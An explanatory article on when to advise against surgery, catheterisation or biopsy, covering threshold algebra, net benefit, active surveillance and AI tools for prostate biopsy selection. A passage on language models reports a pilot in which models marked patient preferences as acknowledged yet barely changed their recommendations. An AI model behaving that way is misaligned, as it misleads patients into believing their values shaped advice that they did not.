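# When AI should advise against surgery, catheterisation or biopsy

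## How the choice between acting and waiting is made

Surgery, catheterisation and biopsy all injure the patient slightly in the hope of a larger benefit. A surgeon cuts, a cardiologist threads a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart, and in a biopsy a doctor removes a piece of tissue to examine it for disease. The alternative is conservative management, which means care without the invasive procedure, such as medicines, physiotherapy or monitoring, or no treatment at all. Software increasingly helps doctors and patients choose between the two. Decision support gives a clinician a risk score, a flag or a recommendation for a particular patient. A decision aid sets out the options and their outcomes for patients to help them choose. Doctors and patients also ask language models, AI systems that answer in text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In hospitals, a multidisciplinary team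 of specialists often decides on a patient's treatment jointly, and may consider any of these outputs when it meets.

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a painless inguinal hernia, a bulge in the groin where tissue from the abdomen pushes through the muscle wall. A surgeon could close the gap with a mesh next month or leave the hernia alone.

Repairing an inguinal hernia can cause chronic groin pain. *Operative versus conservative management for inguinal hernia* (Picciochi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 12% of patients, and *A European algorithm and strategy for management of chronic postoperative inguinal pain* gives a range of roughly 8% to 17% for pain bad enough to limit what the patient can do. If the hernia is left untreated, bowel can get stuck in the gap (incarceration), and the patient then needs an emergency repair, which is more dangerous than a planned one. *Twelve-year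 outcomes of watchful waiting versus surgery* (Van den Dop, Van Egmond and colleagues, 2023) reports that this happened to 10 of 255 men who had waited in a Dutch and Belgian trial, after a median follow-up of 12 years.

The two choices also differ in how easily the man can reverse them. Nobody can undo the operation or reliably cure the pain it may leave. If he waits, he can still have the repair next year, provided the hernia has not incarcerated and he is still fit for surgery.

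### The intervention threshold

In the hernia case the diagnosis is known. More often the doctor only suspects a disease and must decide how strong the suspicion has to be before a procedure makes sense. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, answered that question in 1975 with a short piece of algebra, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates.

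Call the probability that the patient has the disease *p*. There are four possible outcomes, and each gets a number (a utility) for how good it is:

- *U*₁: the doctor acts and the patient has the disease
- *U*₂: the doctor acts and the patient does not have it
- *U*₃: the doctor does not act and the patient has the disease
- *U*₄: the doctor does not act and the patient does not have it

The expected value of acting is *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂, and the expected value of not acting is *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄. Acting is better when the first sum is larger. Now write *B* for *U*₁ − *U*₃, the benefit of the procedure to a patient who has the disease, and *H* for *U*₄ − *U*₂, its harm to a patient who does not. The condition becomes *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, and solving for *p* gives

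*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold: the probability of disease above which acting should do more good than harm.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a patient who has a suspicious lump removed gains 45 weeks of healthy life if the lump is cancer and loses 5 weeks if it is harmless, counting recovery and the small chance of a serious complication. The probability of cancer above which surgery is better on average is then 5/(45 + 5), or 10%. Among 100 patients with a 6% probability of cancer, operating on everyone gains 6 × 45 = 270 weeks and loses 94 × 5 = 470, so the group is better off without surgery. At 15%, operating on everyone gains 675 weeks and loses 425, so surgery is the better choice.

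The threshold changes when either quantity changes. If a gentler technique reduces the harm to one week, the threshold falls to about 2%. If removing a cancer would gain only 15 weeks because the patient is old and has a bad heart, the threshold rises to 25%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives real examples of both extremes. A doctor may treat malaria on a fairly weak suspicion because it kills quickly, but wants near certainty before starting toxic chemotherapy for a spot on the lung.

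Many procedures are themselves tests, and a biopsy or a catheter examination can hurt someone who turns out to be healthy. For these cases, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in place of one in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not be reassuring enough to change the plan. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds.

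The algebra is sound, but its inputs are hard to obtain. *U*₁ to *U*₄ depend on what the patient cares about as well as on medical facts, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine a threshold, despite several attempts.

The word "risk" can mislead, because a patient at high risk will not necessarily benefit from a procedure. Risk is the chance of a bad outcome, while the treatment effect is the difference the procedure makes to that outcome. A frail patient may be very likely to die and gain nothing from an operation.

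Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a heart drug to show how a treatment's effectiveness changes the risk threshold for giving it. The drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and gives 1% of those who take it a serious side effect, assumed for simplicity to be as bad as a heart attack. For a patient with a 10% risk of heart attack, the expected benefit equals the expected harm, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive the general rule for patients whose diagnosis is already certain: treatment is justified when the untreated risk exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction. They also weight the threshold by the patient's preferences, so it doubles for a patient who dreads the side effect twice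 as much as the heart attack.

A model that predicts only risk therefore supplies just one of the numbers needed for the decision. The treatment effect has to come from another source, preferably randomised trials. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) warn in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* that a trial can show a benefit on average even when many low-risk participants got none.

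### Net benefit

Suppose now that a hospital has a model and wants to know whether following it would do patients any good. The usual measures of accuracy do not settle this, because they ignore what happens to people after a right or wrong prediction. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a different score, net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a group of *n* patients and an intervention threshold *t*, it is

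net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

True positives are patients with the disease whom the rule sends for the procedure, and false positives are patients without it whom the rule also sends. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, after the false positives are multiplied by *t*/(1 − *t*) to put both in the same units. This conversion rate is *H*/*B* from the previous derivation. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) points out that the link runs in both directions, so anyone who names a threshold has also stated how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless procedure.

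Vickers and colleagues use an imaginary study of men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a cancer dangerous enough to be worth finding. A second test detects 40% of those cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. If 1,000 men take the test, 40 with dangerous cancer and 90 without it go on to biopsy. At a 10% threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, the same as biopsying none. The test is therefore useful even though it misses 60 of the 100 dangerous cancers.

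But the test is useful only to people who accept roughly that threshold. A man with young children who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk should ignore the test, because at that threshold its net benefit is about 0.035, compared with about 0.053 for biopsying everyone. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. A rule is worth using if it has the highest net benefit across the thresholds that reasonable patients and doctors might hold.

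Net benefit also helps detect predicted risks that are too high or too low, which a common accuracy measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not detect. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Vickers and colleagues note that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Yet a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer would then be told that his risk is 4%, and would reasonably decline the biopsy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which compares 32 performance measures, lists a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit among the essentials, along with a check of calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match observed ones.

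### Waiting with the option to act

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. Doctors can usually also wait and act later if needed, in one of two ways. In watchful waiting, they leave a condition untreated unless symptoms appear or worsen. In active surveillance, they test the patient on a schedule and treat the condition if set signs of progression appear. The literature often uses the two terms interchangeably, and much of what economists call watchful waiting includes periodic tests.

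Adding this possibility can overturn the verdict of the threshold formula. Imagine 100 patients with a small abnormality on a scan. In 20 of them it will grow and, untreated, cost each 60 weeks of healthy life. In the other 80 it will never do anything. An operation prevents the loss but costs anyone who has it 10 weeks. Operating on everybody costs 1,000 weeks and never operating costs 1,200, so operating looks better. (The formula agrees: *B* is 50 and *H* is 10, the threshold is about 17%, and the risk is 20%.)

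If the doctors instead scan all 100 patients every year and operate only where the abnormality grows, patients lose 200 weeks to the 20 operations. If those 20 patients each lose another 5 weeks because of the delay, and all 100 lose a week each to the scans and the worry, the total loss is 400 weeks, far less than with either alternative. Waiting is better here because the doctors find out who needs the operation before anyone has had it.

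The advantage of waiting shrinks or disappears if the assumptions change. If the growth does lasting damage before a scan reveals it, so that each delayed operation loses the patient 45 weeks instead of 5, the total lost by waiting is 1,200 weeks and immediate surgery is better. If the abnormality will grow in 90 patients out of 100, the total is 1,450 weeks, because nearly everyone still has the operation, but late. If 10 of the 20 patients who need surgery stop coming to their appointments, or become too ill for an operation in the meantime, the total more than doubles, to 850 weeks. And if the scan cannot distinguish growth from stability, the doctors learn nothing by waiting.

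Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, apply methods from finance to this choice. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. Their example is the abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. At each check-up the patient's state may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. They start the calculation at the last check-up, find the best choice for each state, and work backwards one check-up at a time, so that the value of waiting includes the value of making the best choice at the next check-up. Patients with very little to gain from treatment are discharged, those with a lot to gain are treated at once, and those in between stay under observation.

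Meyer and Rees (2012) find in *Watchfully waiting* that greater uncertainty about how a disease will develop makes waiting more attractive in most cases, although this may not hold when the patient's health already tends to improve.

*Watchful waiting to surgery in men* (Yeow, Aiolfi and colleagues, 2024) pooled long-term data from three randomised trials on 592 men with hernias who had started by waiting. After one year 28.7% had had the operation, after five years 51.5%, and after ten years 70.6%. Men usually switched because of increasing pain, and only 4.4% of those who switched did so because of incarceration. Waiting was therefore fairly safe, but for most men it only postponed the operation.

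It is less clear whether the men benefited from postponing surgery. Van den Dop and colleagues found no difference in quality of life after 12 years, but 37.7% of the men assigned to wait regretted it, against 18.0% of those assigned to surgery. The regret figures are less reliable than the counts of operations because the researchers reached only 200 of 488 men by telephone. Picciochi and colleagues rated all three trials as having a high risk of bias, mainly because the men reporting their own pain knew which treatment they had received.

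Their review also reports that the men who waited had follow-up examinations, and written instructions or a telephone number to use if things got worse. Software that recommends waiting to a patient who has none of this is recommending something the trials did not test.

### Mistakes in both directions

An error of commission is harm from doing a procedure that should not have been done, and an error of omission is harm from not doing one that should have been. Both are common in medicine, but not equally easy to see.

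The choice is difficult partly because of overdiagnosis, which means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosis is correct, so the patient may really have a tumour but would have died of something else without ever noticing it. Overtreatment means treating a patient who would have done as well or better without the treatment. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) identifies two sources of overtreatment, which are treating overdiagnosed conditions and using treatments that the best evidence shows to have no benefit. Surveillance reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. According to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, repeated testing causes anxiety, carries physical risks and often leads to treatment anyway.

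Overdiagnosis can be seen in a population, for example when screening finds many more cancers while deaths hardly change, but never in an individual patient. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, calls this the core of the problem. A woman whose surgeon removed a harmless tumour looks just like one whose surgeon saved her life, and both are likely to be grateful, whereas a patient who waited and then died is much more conspicuous.

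This matters for software because developers train and test most diagnostic models on whether disease was present, so a model that finds more harmless tumours is counted as better. Moynihan and colleagues make the same criticism of diagnostic tests in general, which researchers usually judge on whether they detect a disease and seldom on whether they detect the stages of it that matter.

Mistaken decisions to withhold surgery can be hard to detect. If doctors don't operate because a model predicts death, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction, even if surgery could have prevented it.

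Software adds another source of error, automation bias, where people follow a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. Experimenters have produced it in radiologists by showing them wrong AI assessments of mammograms. It can lead to a needless biopsy after a false flag or a missed cancer after a false all-clear.

### Who sets the threshold

Any output that leads to a decision has a threshold behind it somewhere. Where it sits depends on the form of the advice.

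When a model gives only a risk score, such as 4%, a doctor, a patient or a guideline panel decides whether that is high enough to act on. This is the most transparent arrangement, but it does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the threshold. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) examined an American guideline for healthy women at raised risk of breast cancer. It recommends annual surveillance if the predicted five-year risk is below 1.7% and some form of preventive treatment if it is higher. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a 1.7% threshold implies that treatment does about 58 times as much good to a woman who would have developed cancer as it does harm to one who would not. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for the figure in the guideline's documentation, and thought it curious that it does not vary with age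 or other illnesses. Their literature search suggests that this is normal, and that people who choose thresholds in practice generally do not derive them from the formula.

When the AI gives only a flag, such as a box drawn around a spot on a scan, the threshold is built into the software. The developer chooses the probability at which the box appears, though the hospital can sometimes change it. The doctor sees only whether there is a box. Programmers often use 50% by default. Dominitz and Manski call this a convention, well motivated only when the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified. Here the errors are a missed cancer and a needless biopsy, which are not equally harmful.

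A recommendation ("refer for angiography", "do not operate") combines a risk estimate, a threshold, and assumptions about the treatment effect and what patients want. The developer chooses all of these or takes them from a guideline. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some decision support as medical devices, used to expect software outside its oversight to offer the clinician more than one option. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes new guidance that relaxes this and no longer strictly rules out risk scores. Software may now give a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA does not define how a developer should judge that. The FDA could also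 withdraw this permission. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, from FDA Law Blog, explains that the agency still considers that such software fails one of the legal criteria for exemption, but has chosen not to enforce the rule.

A language model in conversation usually has no explicit threshold for recommending surgery over waiting. Its leaning depends on its training and on how the user phrases the question, so researchers have to infer it from the answers. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two patient cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and had them rate the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5. With no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Basu then added preferences, such as a wish to put quality of life before length of life. The models marked the preference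 as acknowledged every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The exact scores deserve little weight because this was a pilot with only two cases and self-assigned ratings. The gap between acknowledging a preference and acting on it is still worrying, since a patient would see only the acknowledgement.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, ran a larger test with 50 dilemmas, each offering two medically defensible recommendations. They put each case once to 25 physicians and ten times to each of 12 language models. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent where the physicians disagreed most. Most models' priorities fell within the range found among the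 physicians. The concern is that patients who all consult one model would mostly meet a single threshold for acting, instead of the range they would meet across 25 doctors. However, Chandak and colleagues wrote their cases to make deferral difficult, so their results are weak evidence of how readily a model would advise a patient to wait.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) comes closer to that question by comparing models with physicians on whether a patient can manage at home, needs a visit or needs further medical resources. Most models did about as well as the physicians on the basic cases, but several recommended self-care substantially less often. Superficial changes in how a patient presented the problem could also change the advice.

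## Prostate cancer: AI that spares men a biopsy

Doctors find most prostate cancers through a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. Cancer raises the PSA level, but so do infections and the harmless enlargement that comes with age, so a man with a raised level usually has an MRI scan next. A radiologist scores the scan on the PI-RADS scale, from 1 (dangerous cancer is very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Doctors may also divide the PSA level by the volume of the prostate to get the PSA density, because a large healthy prostate makes more PSA than a small one. A common cut-off for PSA density is 0.15.

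If these results look suspicious, a urologist takes a dozen or more thin cores of tissue with a needle. A pathologist then puts any cancer into one of five grade groups. Cancers in grade group 1 have a low risk of progressing, and researchers usually count only group 2 and above as clinically significant, meaning worth finding. A man diagnosed with cancer can have his prostate removed (prostatectomy), have radiotherapy, or go on active surveillance.

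The biopsy is unpleasant but rarely dangerous. *Prospective validation of an AI software for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer* (Sunoqrot, Segre and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study of 89 men, reports that two men developed infections afterwards, one of whom went to hospital, and a third fainted. The diagnosis can do more harm than the biopsy itself, because a man who learns that he has a grade group 1 cancer faces years of tests and may choose an operation for a tumour that would never have troubled him. Sparing him the biopsy also prevents this overdiagnosis.

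### Fifteen years of monitoring

The best evidence for leaving early prostate cancer alone comes from ProtecT, a British trial. Between 1999 and 2009, its researchers found cancer still confined to the prostate in 2,664 men aged 50 to 69 who had taken a PSA test. Of these, 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned to active monitoring, prostatectomy or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported their outcomes after a median of 15 years. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues reported the side effects in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*.

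| Outcome | Active monitoring | Prostatectomy | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body (metastases) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Any clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy by the end | 61.1% | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
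| Had erections sufficient for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Urinated at least twice a night, year 12 | 47% | 34% | 48% |
| Had faecal leakage, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Per 1,000 men, choosing surgery over monitoring prevented about 47 cases of metastasis and left roughly 90 to 130 more men wearing pads. Few men in any group died of the cancer. Over the 15 years, 356 of the 1,643 men died, 45 of them from prostate cancer.

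The trial did not prove that the three choices are equally safe. With so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval for surgery compared with monitoring runs from a 69% reduction in prostate cancer deaths to a 39% increase. Among men aged 65 or over, 5.9% of the monitored group died of the disease, compared with about 3% of each treated group. Monitoring showed no such disadvantage in younger men. Hamdy and colleagues advise caution about this age difference, which did not appear in two similar trials.

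ProtecT also tested monitoring with the option of later treatment, rather than no treatment at all. Six in ten of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, and only a quarter were alive at the end of follow-up without having had any treatment for the cancer.

Every man in the ProtecT trial had already had a biopsy, yet doctors still often underestimated the cancer. Among 488 men who had surgery within a year, 32% had a higher grade of cancer in the removed prostate than the biopsy had shown. About half of the men who later developed metastases had started in grade group 1. The trial used neither modern MRI nor targeted biopsies, so today's doctors probably misjudge fewer tumours. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of low-risk disease, warns for this reason against applying ProtecT's figures directly to men on surveillance now. The trial is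 good evidence for not immediately treating a cancer that doctors have found and are watching, but much weaker evidence for not looking for one.

### Choosing whom to biopsy

When software advises a man against a biopsy, any cancer he has goes unfound. Sushentsev, Arya and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency*. It uses three inputs to produce one number for how likely a biopsy is to find a cancer of grade group 2 or higher. In order of importance, the inputs are the radiologist's PI-RADS score, a risk score that a deep-learning program called Pi computes from the MRI images, and the PSA density. Pi also measures the prostate volume used to calculate the density.

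The researchers trained the system on 770 men and applied it, unchanged, to the records of 252 others from six British hospitals. Hospital teams had already chosen 137 of these men for biopsy without using the system. Of those, 79 had significant cancer, 17 had grade group 1 cancer and 41 had no cancer. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the teams had followed the system at two settings.

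At the cautious setting, the software would have spared the men 28 biopsies. Twenty of these had found no cancer, seven had found grade group 1 cancer, and one had found a significant cancer, which the software would have missed. At the less cautious setting, it would have spared them 46 biopsies but missed four significant cancers.

The software should also be compared with simple rules, which a hospital can use without buying anything. One rule, based on British guidance, is to biopsy men with a PI-RADS score of at least 4 or a PSA density of at least 0.15. It would have avoided nine biopsies and missed the same single cancer as the software's cautious setting. At that setting, the software spared 19 more men a biopsy than the rule would have, without missing any more cancers.

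Sushentsev and colleagues summarise the results mainly with ratios. "Biopsy efficiency", the number of significant cancers found for each biopsy that finds none, rises by 79% at the cautious setting and by 236% at the less cautious one. Such ratios can mislead because they tend to rise whenever doctors biopsy only the most obvious cases, however many cancers they miss. The detection rate falls only from 31% to 30% between the two settings, but three more men with cancer would have gone undiagnosed. The fall looks trivial because the rate is calculated across all 252 men, most of whom had no known significant cancer.

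### When the trade is worth making

Net benefit avoids both problems by subtracting needless biopsies from cancers found, at the exchange rate that the intervention threshold *t* implies. Here a needless biopsy is one that finds either nothing or a grade group 1 cancer. The hospital teams found 79 significant cancers and did 58 needless biopsies, so their net benefit is

79/252 − (58/252) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

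At the cautious setting the figures are 78 and 31, and at the bolder setting 75 and 16. The results at three thresholds are:

| | Hospital teams | Cautious setting | Bolder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 137 | 109 | 91 |
| Significant cancers found | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| Needless biopsies | 58 | 31 | 16 |
| Net benefit at a 2% threshold | **0.309** | 0.307 | 0.296 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.288 | **0.296** | 0.291 |
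| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.256 | 0.279 | **0.282** |

Switching from the teams' decisions to the cautious setting misses one more significant cancer and avoids 27 needless biopsies. The switch is worthwhile if *t*/(1 − *t*) is greater than 1/27, which means *t* is above 1/28, or 3.6%. This is the share of the 28 cancelled biopsies that would have found a significant cancer.

The bolder setting should be compared with the cautious one, since a hospital that has the software can use either. Switching from cautious to bolder raises the number of avoided biopsies from 28 to 46, which spares 18 more men but misses three more cancers. The switch is worthwhile only for someone whose threshold is above 3/18, or 16.7%. The same calculation for the bolder setting on its own gives 4/46, or 8.7%, which wrongly makes it look acceptable to anyone with a 10% threshold.

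So a man who would want a biopsy at a 2% risk of significant cancer should have the one the hospital team recommended. For thresholds between about 4% and 17%, the cautious setting is best. Its advantage over the teams is very small at 5%, but at 10% it is equivalent to avoiding about 71 needless biopsies per 1,000 men without missing any cancer.

These figures are uncertain because the first one depends on a single patient. If the software had missed three cancers among the 28 men instead of one, the break-even threshold would have been 10.7%. The 95% confidence interval for one cancer in 28 runs from about 0.1% to 18%, so the cautious setting could still be a bad choice for most men.

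The formula also gives every significant cancer the same weight, but the missed ones were mild. None measured more than 6 millimetres in the biopsy cores, and none had the tissue patterns that pathologists associate with aggressive disease. Sushentsev and colleagues cite ProtecT's low death rates to argue that men with such cancers would probably come to no harm in the medium term. That is plausible, and it would make the trade-off better than the formula implies. However, the monitored men in ProtecT knew they had cancer and had regular tests because of it.

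The study may overstate the software's performance for two reasons. Two radiologists reviewed the PI-RADS scores before the researchers entered them, and a busy hospital might supply less reliable scores. Many of the researchers also work for, advise or own shares in Lucida Medical, which sells Pi. Pi is already in use. Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) describes a pilot at up to 15 hospitals, although the pilot aims to speed up diagnosis rather than reduce biopsies.

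### After the diagnosis

A man who chooses surveillance after a biopsy finds low-grade cancer soon has to decide whether to have another biopsy. Doctors usually recommend a second one to confirm the result, and they often recommend treatment if it shows a higher grade.

*Development and validation of a digital pathology artificial intelligence (DPAI)-derived risk score* (Mabey, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict that upgrade from digital images of the first biopsy. The researchers trained it on 998 patients and tested it on 296 others who were eligible for surveillance. Men with higher scores were more likely to be upgraded, and the score added information to the standard risk categories. Predicted risks ranged from 10–15% to about 85%. Most of the researchers work for Myriad Genetics or PathomIQ, which both have a commercial interest in such tests.

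The predicted risk was about the same whether the second biopsy came after one year, eighteen months or two years. If tumours were becoming more dangerous over time, later biopsies should find more upgrades. Mabey and colleagues infer that the first biopsy had often misjudged the cancer, which fits the high rate of regrading at surgery in ProtecT. A man with a misgraded tumour gains nothing by postponing the second biopsy. If the model's percentages are accurate, a man with an 85% risk should have that biopsy soon, while a man with a 10% risk could reasonably postpone it.

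Later in surveillance, radiologists, not software, compare each new MRI scan with the earlier ones using a scale called PRECISE. Scores of 1 and 2 mean the visible tumour has shrunk or faded, 3 means it has not changed, and 4 and 5 mean it has progressed. Giganti, Leni and colleagues (2026), in *Multicentre validation of the PRECISE scoring system for prostate MRI*, collected the records of 1,667 men at 22 centres. About 1,250 had a biopsy straight after their first follow-up scan, and 300 of those biopsies showed progression to grade group 2 or higher.

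If doctors had biopsied only the men with a score of 4 or 5, 70% of the men would have avoided the procedure. Giganti and colleagues put the risk of a missed progression among them at 15%. The scans missed 129 of the 300 men who had progressed, or 43%. By the earlier calculation, relying on the scan alone makes sense only for someone whose threshold is above about 15%. The risk of missing progression to grade group 3 or higher, which is more dangerous, was much lower, at 3.3% (29 of 877 men).

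An unchanged scan is more reassuring for men who have never had a visible tumour. Five years after a stable first follow-up scan, 78% of these men were still free of progression, compared with 49% of those with a visible tumour. Giganti and colleagues suggest fewer biopsies for the first group and continued vigilance for the second. Doctors at each centre decided when to biopsy, and they may have done so sooner in men with a stable scan but a worrying PSA level. The true risk in men with stable scans could therefore be somewhat lower.

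Software may eventually take over some of this reading, but doctors cannot assume that a program that works at diagnosis will also work during active surveillance. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reports that a program tested in 600 men had an AUC for significant cancer of 0.81 overall, but a significantly lower AUC in men on active surveillance.

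### A schedule and a stopping rule

Under ProtecT's monitoring plan, nurses and doctors measured PSA every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of at least 50% within a year, or any worry by the patient or doctor, led to a review, which could result in more monitoring, further tests or treatment.

A PSA rise should lead to further tests rather than straight to surgery, because the level can go up for harmless reasons. Where MRI is available, it is sensible to repeat the scan after a worrying PSA result, repeat the biopsy if the scan shows progression, and discuss treatment if the biopsy shows a higher grade. A man whose tumour is visible but stable on MRI also needs periodic biopsies, given how many such tumours Giganti and colleagues found to have progressed. There is no agreed timetable. *European Society of Urogenital Radiology (ESUR) perspectives*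 attributes the differences between national guidelines to uncertainty about how far MRI can replace other tests during follow-up.

Agreeing on the triggers in advance protects against overtreatment as well as delay. In ProtecT, many of the men who switched to treatment in the early years did so without evidence of progression, which Hamdy and colleagues attributed to anxiety in the patients or their doctors. Delay is also a risk. According to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*, the trial's staff told men that the cancer might progress undetected and that they could miss the chance of a cure.

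Surveillance also needs a stopping point, because it makes sense only while a man would accept treatment and could live long enough to benefit. Hamdy and colleagues cite an American trial in which surgery or radiotherapy brought no survival benefit to men with many other illnesses. Once a man on surveillance can no longer benefit from treatment, another scan or biopsy can only cause him trouble, and he should move to watchful waiting.

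All of this is harder for a man who has had no biopsy, because he has no diagnosis and may have no clinic expecting him back. To address this, Sushentsev and colleagues suggest PSA tests every three months for, say, three years, with a repeat MRI at the first sign of trouble. Of the 28 men whom the cautious setting would have spared a biopsy, 15 had a PI-RADS score of 3, meaning the radiologist had seen something doubtful. Advising these men against a biopsy is incomplete unless the advice includes dates for their next tests.

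### Men who are told not to have one

The software is meant to spare men the harm of a biopsy, but only a biopsy can reliably show whether sparing them was right, which limits what old records can prove. Of the 252 men in the British study, 115 never had a biopsy, and the researchers assumed that they had no significant cancer. This assumption makes both the teams and the software appear to miss fewer cancers than they did. It has little effect on the comparison between them as long as the software would also have advised against a biopsy for those men.

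A bigger difficulty is that all the men the software would have spared a biopsy actually had one. The man whose cancer it would have missed was diagnosed and received whatever care followed. Nobody knows whether he would have kept up with PSA tests after an all-clear from the software, or when his doctors would have found the tumour. A hospital that adopted the software would also learn less about the software's mistakes as it biopsied fewer men, unless it followed up those it sent home.

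Randomised trials that did not use AI have tested omitting biopsies, with encouraging results. HealthDay's *Omitting Biopsy With Negative MRI Reduces Detection of Clinically Insignificant Prostate Cancer* describes a Swedish screening trial by Jonas Hugosson and colleagues. All men with a raised PSA level had an MRI scan. One group then had a biopsy whatever the scan showed, and the other had one only if the scan showed something suspicious. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that in the first round of screening, doctors found clinically insignificant cancer in 80 men in the first group and 39 in the second. In the second round, they found it in 69 and 18. The researchers judged the risk from delayed diagnosis to be very low, although the median follow-up was only 3.9 years.

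That trial covers men with a clear scan. For doubtful scans, the closest evidence is PRIMARY2, a randomised trial that used PET-CT scans with a radioactive tracer that binds to prostate cancer cells to help decide who needed a biopsy. It enrolled men with a PI-RADS score of 3, or of 2 with other risk factors. According to OncoDaily's *PRIMARY2*, about half avoided a biopsy. The 28 men in the British study had the same PI-RADS scores, so a similar trial of the software should be feasible.

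The prospective AI studies of 2025 and 2026 address a different question. In the Norwegian study, by Sunoqrot and colleagues, urologists biopsied every area that either a radiologist or the software had marked as suspicious. The researchers set the software to be sensitive, and 13 of the 76 men had a biopsy only because of its flag. Three of those 13 (23%) had significant cancer. The extra biopsies are worthwhile for anyone whose threshold for having one is below 23%, but the software increased the number of biopsies. With a stricter cut-off, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, the software would have sent four fewer men for biopsy than the radiologist did.

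Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a randomised trial of 50 men at the University of Arkansas, with main results due in 2028. Men in both groups have a biopsy. The researchers hope that AI guidance will raise the detection of significant cancer from 15% to at least 42%.

PARADIGM, an international trial led by University College London, is much larger. It aims to test whether AI can match expert radiologists at detecting significant cancer, according to MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026). The registration on Syfrah states that the AI and the radiologist read each scan independently and that both readings then guide the biopsies. This design should measure accuracy reliably, but it will not show what happens to men who go without a biopsy on the software's advice.

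It is also uncertain whether doctors would act on such advice. Sushentsev and colleagues intend their system to support a multidisciplinary team, which could overrule it. The evidence on how AI changes radiologists' readings is mixed. EMJ's *AI Improves Prostate Cancer Biopsy Selection* (2026) summarises a study in which five readers chose patients for biopsy better with AI reports than without, and the least experienced improved most. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy, even though trainees often changed their scores after seeing the AI's output.

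Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and devices, published draft guidance on such tools in October 2026. The guidance recommends five of them for highlighting possible cancers on MRI, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026). NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* explains that this type of approval is conditional on collecting more evidence. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan lists fewer unnecessary biopsies among the benefits that researchers still have to establish.

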